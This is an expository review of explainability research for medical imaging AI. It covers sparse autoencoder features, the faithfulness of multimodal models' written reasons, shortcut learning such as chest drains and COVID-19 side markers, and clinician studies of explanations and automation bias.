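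An intervention can at least show whether a feature affects the output. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) tested this on a mammogram model. The study rewrote 2,048 values as 16,384 features and ranked them by their average activity in images with and without a finding, such as suspicious calcification. Setting all but about ten top features for each group to zero nearly preserved the model's AUC in several cases. Removing more than ten of the top features made the AUC drop sharply.

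This is evidence that the features affect predictions as a group, but not that each one does. One of them responded to a background area in images both with and without calcification, and Nakka infers that the model partly relies on irrelevant cues. He did not switch that feature off by itself, so it might contribute little. The features' names are also uncertain. Nakka writes that seven of the top ten calcification features were strongly active in the area radiologists had marked, while the mass features matched the marked areas poorly. But the ten mass features scored higher on his measure of localisation, averaging about 0.17, compared with 0.11 for the ten calcification features.

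In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They had a language model name each of MAIRA-2's features using only text, then tested how well each name predicted when the feature would be active. Only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. One of the best, at 0.96, was about placing or removing chest tubes.

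Bouzid and colleagues then strengthened individual features while MAIRA-2 wrote its reports, and a language model judged the changes. If a feature's name was accurate, strengthening it should have changed only the named content. For the most successful feature, this happened in 11.3% of reports. Overall, strengthening features did influence the reports, but unrelated changes were more common than intended ones. For example, strengthening a feature named for notifying doctors by telephone added a pneumothorax to a report that had ruled one out. Radiologists phone colleagues about urgent findings, so the feature may have represented both the phone call and the kind of finding that prompts it.

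Wesp and colleagues had better results naming features. A model picked the right description out of five for 83 of 100 features in one network and 70 in another, while guessing would get 20 right. However, they tested only the 100 features that looked most consistent, a copy of the same model had written the descriptions, and no clinicians took part. Ten features could recover up to 87.8% of a network's performance at identifying anatomy. This shows that the features contain useful information, but they did not alter any features to see whether a diagnosis changed.

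Khosravi, a radiology resident, hopes such methods will let hospitals audit how models reason. The mammogram and report-writing experiments support the narrower use of finding a suspicious feature, such as one for chest tubes, and then testing it by changing both images and the model's internal values.

### Written reasons

Written reasons are the easiest explanations for doctors to use, but also the easiest to mistake for descriptions of the model's computation. A multimodal model generates text one piece at a time, based on the image, the instructions and the text so far. Training on radiology reports makes it likely to produce what radiologists write, whatever feature of the image led to the diagnosis.

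In some systems, the written reason can describe the classifier's computation only by luck. After the classifier has finished, *KANEx* (2026) gives a language model the X-ray, a heatmap and the diagnosis, and instructs it to explain how the findings support that diagnosis. If the classifier wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax because of a drain, the language model would still be instructed to support that diagnosis. Its text is best read as the case a radiologist might make for the diagnosis.

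When one model produces both the diagnosis and the reasons, researchers can start by checking whether it needs the image to produce them. *CheXthought* (2026) reports a test in which several models were asked to interpret a chest X-ray step by step but were not given one. Every model described abnormal findings every time. Fluent visual detail is therefore not evidence that a model used an image or even received one.

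*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares two versions of a model on questions about radiology images. One still answered 51% of the questions correctly when the images were blank, which was 81% of its accuracy with real images. The other had the same accuracy with real images, but 71% of its answers stayed the same when the researchers shuffled the images. Neither figure proves that a model ignored the image in a particular case. A model that guesses well without an image can still use one when it has it, and an answer may stay the same after shuffling because "no" is correct for both patients. But if a model would have given the same answer without the image, its written description of the image is hard to accept as the reason for that answer.

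*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) adds a harder test by replacing the image with a similar one from another case. A model that passes all these tests depends on the image, but may not depend on the finding it mentions. The pneumothorax classifier would pass if it were attached to a language model, because removing the image would also remove the drain it relies on.

A heatmap can be shown beside the text to indicate which finding the model used. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared heatmaps from several medical models with how changing parts of the image affected their answers. The highlighted areas overlapped with the relevant region no more than random areas did. For most of the models, the parts with more attention tended to have less effect on the answer. The paper concludes that looking at these heatmaps is not a reliable way to check whether an answer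 rests on the right evidence, but it doesn't claim that every such explanation fails.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text could influence the diagnosis. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) proposes testing this by changing a medical detail in the model's reasoning, such as the side of the chest or the severity of a finding, putting the edited text back, and checking whether the answer changes to match. If "left" becomes "right" and the model still diagnoses a left pneumothorax, the answer didn't depend on that statement. If the answer changes, the model may have reasoned from the text, or it may match its answer to whatever text it receives. The paper tries to distinguish between these two explanations.

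A model's written explanation can be unfaithful even when the model uses it to reach a diagnosis. A drain in the image might lead the model to write "visible lung edge", and those words might then lead it to diagnose a pneumothorax. Editing the words would change the diagnosis, which would show that the diagnosis depends on them, but not that the drain prompted them. To check that, researchers have to edit the image. If they paint out the drain without changing the lung, and "visible lung edge" disappears from the report, the model wrote those words because of the drain.

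## Can explanations expose a classifier that relies on the wrong cues?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, like the chest drain in the pneumothorax example. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital workflows and demographic imbalances as possible sources of shortcuts. Researchers often argue that explanations let developers find shortcuts before a classifier fails at a new hospital, which would serve the aim Lipton called transferability. A deep network has no readable rule like the one that exposed the asthma problem, so developers need post-hoc explanations or some other test.

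### Chest drains in a real dataset

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found the chest-drain problem in a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

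The overall AUC of 0.87 hid the network's weaker performance on untreated pneumothoraces, because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had already been treated with a drain. This weakness matters because untreated pneumothoraces can be life-threatening, while treated ones are usually benign.

The team used no heatmap or other explanation. They also tried a program that grouped the pneumothorax images by the values in one of the network's last layers. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with more errors and 84% in the group with fewer, so a developer who looked at both groups would probably have noticed the drains. The same program failed to separate the important subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

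A subgroup test shows where a classifier fails but not why. If doctors are more likely to drain large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see, even a classifier that ignored drains might do better on patients with drains. Painting the drains out of the images and retesting the classifier would help to rule out this explanation.

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a skin cancer classifier, approved for sale in Europe, that relied partly on the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. Investigators discovered this by comparing the classifier's output before and after they applied the ink to patients' skin.

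### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported that their classifiers could detect COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained classifiers in the same way to see what the classifiers learned. The negative X-rays came from one American hospital, and the 408 positive ones mostly from figures in scientific publications. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

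The classifiers did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Classifiers trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the original collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. The gap remained with simpler networks, and also when Spanish X-rays counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

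The team then used heatmaps to look for the cause. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between sources. Others highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. The letters were easy to recognise as a shortcut, but the diaphragm was harder to interpret. The researchers attributed its importance to differences in how patients were positioned.

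The researchers also trained a generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a sign of disease, but it also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the image borders. The generator was trained without the classifiers, yet the classifiers reliably gave its altered images the opposite label. This didn't show which changes caused the labels to switch.

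The researchers tested the classifier's reliance on individual features by editing them. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers. This divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by about 280 and multiplied those for the negative image by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None affected the positive image as much as the marker swap, and only about four affected the negative image as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

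DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such classifiers in hospitals. Their study only partly supports this. The researchers used the heatmaps to choose which features to edit, and might not have thought of the shoulders otherwise. But testing on outside data had already exposed the failure, and editing the images confirmed the cause. Some of the groups that originally developed COVID-19 classifiers had also used heatmaps, but DeGrave points out that each group published only one to three, which he considers too few to be likely to reveal a fault.

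The study also shows why good results at another hospital aren't enough. The classifiers relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in both collections. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the old hospital and the new one, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut and still do well at the new one.

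### Skin photographs

In a later study, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two from smartphone apps. They did not start with a list of suspected cues. For each classifier, they trained generators to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. They also modified an existing method so that the generators would change only features that affected the classifier's output, a constraint the COVID-19 generator lacked.

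Two dermatologists independently examined these pairs in a randomised, blinded study. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. The researchers combined the dermatologists' descriptions of thousands of images to see which features each classifier used.

| Feature | Usual effect on the classifiers | Possible medical meaning |
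|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, with one exception | A recognised warning sign |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant | A recognised warning sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair | Usually more benign in magnified images | May show where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
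| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in ordinary photographs | Could be skin tone, shadow or camera settings |

The researchers checked the effect of pinkness by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Pinker images made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. They couldn't reliably edit most of the other features one at a time, so the evidence for their effects is weaker.

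A heatmap would probably have missed the colour shortcut, because a pink tint covers the whole photograph. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, who co-led the work, says heatmaps are a poor fit for dermatology because the relevant features can overlap and differ in texture and tone.

This audit is the best evidence here that explanations can reveal shortcuts nobody had listed in advance. It used ten generators and two dermatologists. All five classifiers had performed poorly on 282 photographs from Stanford, but the audit didn't test whether colour or any other shortcut had caused those errors. The dermatologists could describe only differences they noticed, and the generators revealed little about features that were rare in the photographs.

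### When the developer doesn't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut that a developer did not suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray. They added a hospital tag to every training image from a child who had not reached puberty, so the network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. In other experiments, they added stripes or blurred the background.

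To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the cue, they counted the network as relying on the cue. They also trained normal networks, for which fewer than 10% of images switched with any of the three cues.

The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays as similarity scores, where 1 means the images are identical. The first two numeric columns compare each heatmap with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The last compares the two networks' heatmaps for X-rays without a tag.

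| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag | The two networks compared, no tag in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the image, the heatmaps highlighted it fairly well if the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it if the network ignored it. SmoothGrad's scores on knee X-rays were almost the same in the two cases, at 0.49 and 0.48. A developer who saw a highlighted tag could therefore reject a sound classifier. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background.

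Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last column that heatmaps of untagged images would not show a developer that a network relies on the tag. The figures support this less clearly, because scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so three of the methods produced noticeably different maps for the two networks. But a developer wouldn't normally have a clean network for comparison, and Arun and colleagues found that retraining alone can change a network's heatmaps a lot. An untagged X-ray also has no tag for the heatmap to highlight.

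TCAV, which tests a concept the user chooses, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it rarely raised false alarms. It did not detect the blur, and testing only medical concepts did not reveal the shortcut. The researchers also ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction, but this also required the user to know which images to inspect.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV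 group rejected it, with a median of 2. The other groups had medians of 3 or 4.

These results should worry developers who look at a few heatmaps and see nothing wrong. But they don't show that every method would fail, because the study didn't test generated images of the kind the dermatologists examined. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

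### Foundation models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which developers train on a large collection of images and then adapt to different tasks. These models can also learn shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an analysis of several models based on CLIP, a design that learns to match images with text. The models weren't trained specifically for the diagnostic task, but the results for chest drains were similar to those of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. The paper also cites a comparison of four public X-ray collections in which no architecture coped consistently with a change of dataset. More data doesn't necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. Janizek, one of the COVID-19 researchers, told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing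 the architecture had made little difference, but collecting better data had made a large one.

*RoentMod* (2025) suggests a less obvious kind of shortcut, in which a model trained to detect many findings uses one as a sign of another. For example, a model might raise its score for fluid around the lungs because the heart is enlarged. A heatmap of the heart could look plausible to a radiologist, who might not realise that the model had used the wrong finding. *RoentMod* tests for this by adding findings to real X-rays and rerunning the models. It reports evidence that current models may take such shortcuts.

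Other researchers are looking for shortcuts inside the models. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) tries to identify the parts of a network that respond to annotations on chest X-rays. Its premise is that researchers have repeatedly shown that medical classifiers use shortcuts, but have not shown how the networks compute them.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tests for known and unknown shortcuts separately. Its training set has 576 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the output of RAD-DINO, a foundation model for X-rays, into 12,288 features, and the researchers keep the 120 that best separate the two groups. In one prompt, they ask a language model whether each feature marks a tube, drain or line. In another, they ask only whether it marks something that is not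 itself evidence of a pneumothorax. Comparing the results would show how much it helps to know the shortcut in advance.

### Can anyone prove that a classifier has no shortcuts?

A developer who already suspects a cue can test for it without an explanation. If she has no particular cue in mind, testing the classifier on outside data can show that something is wrong, and reviewing errors or examining generated images may suggest what it is. Heatmaps can also help if the cue is visible and confined to one place.

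Proving that a classifier uses no shortcuts is much harder than finding one, because every method can miss some. Developers usually define subgroups from recorded information such as age, sex or scanner, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that a classifier's failures may not match those records. Grouping images by their values inside the network avoids this problem. However, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so those values may not show the differences that matter.

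Developers can also test the data before they train a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that are each designed to detect one named shortcut. If a network that responds only to sharpness can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, then sharpness is a possible shortcut in that collection. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one COVID-19 collection but not in three others. Those three could still contain shortcuts for which nobody had built a detector.

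Some cues may be impossible for people to recognise. DeGrave notes that networks can predict a patient's race from X-rays and other scans, and that researchers who looked for a clear basis for these predictions could not find one. If a classifier used such a cue as a shortcut, a dermatologist or radiologist comparing two generated images might see no difference worth describing.

A developer can therefore show only that particular cues have little effect on her classifier in the images she has tested. For example, the "normal" networks that Adebayo and colleagues used for comparison had passed tests for a tag, stripes and a blurred background, but they could have relied on another cue that nobody had tested.

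## What do clinicians want from explanations, and do they decide better with them?

Lipton complained in 2017 that hardly anyone had asked doctors what they wanted. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in radiology) at one university's hospitals for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). Forty-three of the 46 were interested in using machine learning at work. They most often wanted it to manage their workflow, take over routine and tedious diagnoses, and flag urgent findings. Very few wanted help with rare or difficult cases.

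Clinicians' most common reason for wanting an explainable model was to trust it and feel confident using it. Many also wanted to check which features had determined the output. These two aims can conflict, because a plausible but unfaithful heatmap may make a radiologist more confident while misleading her about which features the model used.

When explaining their own diagnoses to colleagues, 44 of the 46 participants point to important features of the image, and they wanted something similar from a model. When asked what would make a model explainable, 86% of the senior radiologists and 70% of the residents chose a focus on relevant features, such as quantitative measurements of the image. This preference concerns how the model works, so adding an explanation cannot satisfy it. A faithful explanation can only show whether the model focuses on those features. Fifteen participants also said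 that similar cases helped them decide most of the time, and another 18 said they sometimes did.

About half of the survey's participants had no significant experience with machine learning, so many may have been imagining tools they had never used. The survey also can't show whether the explanations radiologists ask for would improve their diagnoses.

### Liking, understanding, trusting and deciding

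A radiologist may like an explanation, understand it and trust the classifier more because of it, and still get the diagnosis wrong. Researchers therefore need to measure preference, understanding, trust and diagnostic accuracy separately. They can measure preference by asking clinicians to rate or rank explanations. They need to test understanding, because people can think they understand an explanation when they don't. They usually measure trust with questionnaires, and accuracy by comparing clinicians' diagnoses with a reference, such as a biopsy result.

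Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, found in searches up to November 2025, in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The table shows how they classified the results of studies that explicitly measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
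| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Explanations did well on most outcomes, but only two of the six safety tests were positive. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time. The review describes this figure in one place as the rate for deliberately wrong predictions and in another as the rate for predictions in general, which would be much less alarming.

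Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten evaluators. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and eight at low risk, which totals 52 instead of 51. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. The favourable results for understanding also come largely from clinicians' ratings of how clear an explanation was. In one study, tests of 27 ophthalmologists on six types of AI output showed that they had often overestimated how well they understood the outputs.

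One of the eight low-risk studies, the GANterfactual experiment, had mostly lay participants. The review describes diagnostic results for three of the other seven, and none of the three found that explanations improved diagnosis.

### Does the explanation add anything to the prediction?

If doctors who see a prediction and a heatmap do better than doctors who see neither, the prediction alone could be responsible. To measure what the heatmap adds, researchers have to compare doctors who see both with doctors who see only the prediction.

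One of the three low-risk studies, by Jin and colleagues (2024), did this with 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% when they first read the scans unaided, 87.7% when they then saw the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad heatmap was added. The heatmap's gain of 0.8 percentage points amounts to about seven of the 875 readings and was not statistically significant. When the heatmap prompted surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

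The review nevertheless lists this study among its 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Nearly all of that rise came from the prediction, not the explanation. If the review counted other studies the same way, its table overstates how often explanations improve decisions.

Another of the three studies gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer predictions, including maps of the tumour's location. More detail had no significant effect on trust, but it made the output harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest version.

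In the remaining study, which took place in a working emergency department, Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 physicians AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of patients who might have COVID-19. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. The physicians may have ignored the predictions as well as the heatmaps, so this result doesn't show that the heatmaps were at fault. Emergency doctors also have symptoms and laboratory tests to go on, so an X-ray prediction may influence them less than it would influence doctors in an online experiment. By contrast, a study of narrowed carotid arteries reported significantly better diagnoses at three centres.

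Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found a larger gain in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They showed 76 dermatologists 16 magnified photographs each, half of melanomas and half of moles. The dermatologists first saw each photograph with only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same photographs in the same order, with the AI's diagnosis, the characteristics it had detected and outlines of where it had found them. The system was an extended concept bottleneck model trained on dermatologists' annotations.

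Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or from 12.8 to 13.2 correct diagnoses out of 16 per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who took part on site with a dedicated eye-tracking device, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant in a group that small.

All the dermatologists saw the explanations second, and no group saw the AI's diagnosis alone twice. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, so few participants are likely to have remembered their earlier answers. But they might have been more practised or more attentive the second time. Showing half of them the explanations first would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of repetition.

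The explanations may also have raised the dermatologists' accuracy simply by making them agree with the AI more often, which would help whenever the AI was better than they were. It probably was better than most of them, since its accuracy was 86.5% on the test set from which the researchers drew the photographs. In the 753 readings that the researchers used to analyse eye movements, the number that agreed with the AI rose from 644 to 658. This increase is small, but the gain in accuracy was also small.

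### How an average can hide automation bias

In a hypothetical study, three groups of doctors read the same 1,000 chest X-rays. One group works unaided, another sees a pneumothorax classifier's score, and the third sees the score and a heatmap. The classifier gets 900 of the X-rays right. The table shows how many each group diagnoses correctly.

| | X-rays | Unaided | Score | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
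| Classifier right | 900 | 765 | 810 | 870 |
| Classifier wrong | 100 | 85 | 60 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 870 | 900 |

The manufacturer could truthfully report that adding the heatmap raised accuracy from 87% to 90%. But among the 100 patients the classifier got wrong, doctors made 15 errors unaided, 40 with the score alone, and 70 with the heatmap. If many of these patients had a new pneumothorax and no drain, the heatmap would have done the most harm to those in greatest danger.

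Whether the heatmap helps on average depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If e is its error rate, and doctors respond to right and wrong scores as they did in the study, their accuracy is:

score alone: 0.90(1 − e) + 0.60e

score and heatmap: 0.967(1 − e) + 0.30e

The two accuracies are equal when the classifier's error rate, e, is about 0.18. At a new hospital where the classifier was wrong on 30% of X-rays, doctors would be right 81% of the time with the score alone and 77% with the heatmap, even though the heatmap improved accuracy in the study. A useful study must therefore include cases where the AI is wrong and report doctors' accuracy on them separately.

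In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 40 radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, and 54 radiography students. The participants looked for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand, first unaided, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

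| | Unaided | Heatmap | AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| AI wrong, students only | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |

Average accuracy rose by over eight points, but accuracy on the examinations that the AI got wrong fell by almost five. The heatmap alone did not help. On examinations that showed an abnormality, it significantly reduced accuracy, from 65.9% to 57.6%, before the AI's diagnosis raised it to 72.4%. Participants saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so they had to guess what the highlighted area meant. A product that shows both together might do better.

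Accuracy rose, but average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the radiographers, on a scale from 0 to 5. The AI was wrong about 43% of the examinations, so people should have lost trust in it, and trust would be a misleading measure of success here. The accuracy figures are rough, since each participant saw only three examinations and many used a mobile phone.

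### Do explanations protect doctors from wrong advice?

Researchers can test how AI advice affects doctors' decisions by giving them wrong advice on purpose. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues asked 92 radiologists to rate how suspicious each breast looked on 15 pairs of mammograms. The AI advice was wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong, and their errors tended to match the advice in size and direction.

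In one part of the study, the researchers randomly assigned radiologists to see the advice alone, with a heatmap, or with a heatmap and a chart of the factors behind the advice. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where it was available, so they didn't simply ignore it, but they looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. In the other part, some radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. The videos made no significant difference either, so warning doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent errors.

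The drop from 78% to 28% probably overstates the effect of the wrong advice. No group read the mammograms without access to advice, and the breasts with wrong advice may have been harder to judge. With 92 radiologists spread over seven groups, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit from the heatmap. No AI was involved, since the researchers wrote the advice and a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by marking the area most likely to look diseased. The results therefore show how radiologists respond to a plausible heatmap, but not whether a faithful one would have exposed the errors.

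In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 223 physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays, six of which counted in the analysis. Each X-ray came with correct advice, consisting of findings and a diagnosis, and half also had arrows pointing to the relevant area. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042). Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant, perhaps because they had little room to improve.

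Because the advice was always correct, the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if it matched the advice. Arrows that made doctors accept any advice, right or wrong, would have scored just as well. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that their participants would probably have followed wrong advice too, since participants in their earlier study, which used the same X-rays, often did. The researchers left out wrong advice partly because a few errors in only eight cases might have led participants to ignore all of the adviser's advice.

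Choosing how often the AI should be wrong is difficult in such studies. If it is wrong as rarely as a good product, a short experiment will contain too few errors to analyse. If it is wrong much more often, participants may notice and stop relying on it, which they might not do at work. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues limited wrong advice to 27% for this reason. Researchers could instead keep errors rare and use more cases or more doctors.

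Gaube and colleagues also told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists who thought it came from an AI were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses on a seven-point scale, but not significantly more accurate. The other doctors became more accurate with the arrows, but not significantly more confident. A questionnaire about confidence would have misidentified what helped each group.

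The doctors who gain most from good explanations may also be most easily misled by bad ones. Emergency physicians often read X-rays at night without a radiologist, so a correctly placed arrow could help them, but they are less able than radiologists to tell when the arrow is wrong. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, students changed their minds after seeing the heatmap more often than qualified radiographers did, and wrong advice reduced the students' accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the radiographers.

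### A diagnosis, a list or an argument?

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each case included a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no help. The others received text from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

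| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | 2.5 points, not significant | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists did 7.2 points better with step-by-step reasoning than with the diagnosis alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The difference was no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background.

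Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained an error, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw the diagnosis alone. Following it was the right decision in those cases, but the higher rate suggests that they weren't checking the reasoning very closely.

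Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning may have done better partly because the advice was better. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone. The researchers therefore ran a separate analysis of the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this analysis leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference. In another analysis, which used all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's errors, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning.

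The ranked-list results are a warning because doctors normally consider several possible diagnoses, so the format looks familiar. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people less likely to think of a sixth. However, GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases in this format, and the set of errors differed from those in the other formats, so some of the 80% may reflect how convincing those particular mistakes were.

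GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its accuracy here is weak evidence of how accurate current models are. A more accurate model would change how the formats compare, and Spitzer and colleagues think ranked lists might then be more suitable. They also accept that a model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision. If the reasons help, they do so as an argument that a radiologist can check against the scan. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so it is hard to tell from this study whether radiologists' judgement improved or they simply agreed with the AI more often.

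### Explanations that make doctors think again

Both of the positive safety studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues used explanations designed to keep clinicians from automatically agreeing with the AI. In one, 16 readers saw similar cases instead of an overlay on the image, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. According to the review, this improved their accuracy and brought their trust in the AI closer to what its performance justified. In the pneumothorax case, the radiologist might see one archived X-ray of a collapsed lung and another of a re-expanded lung with a drain, then decide for herself which was more like her patient's.

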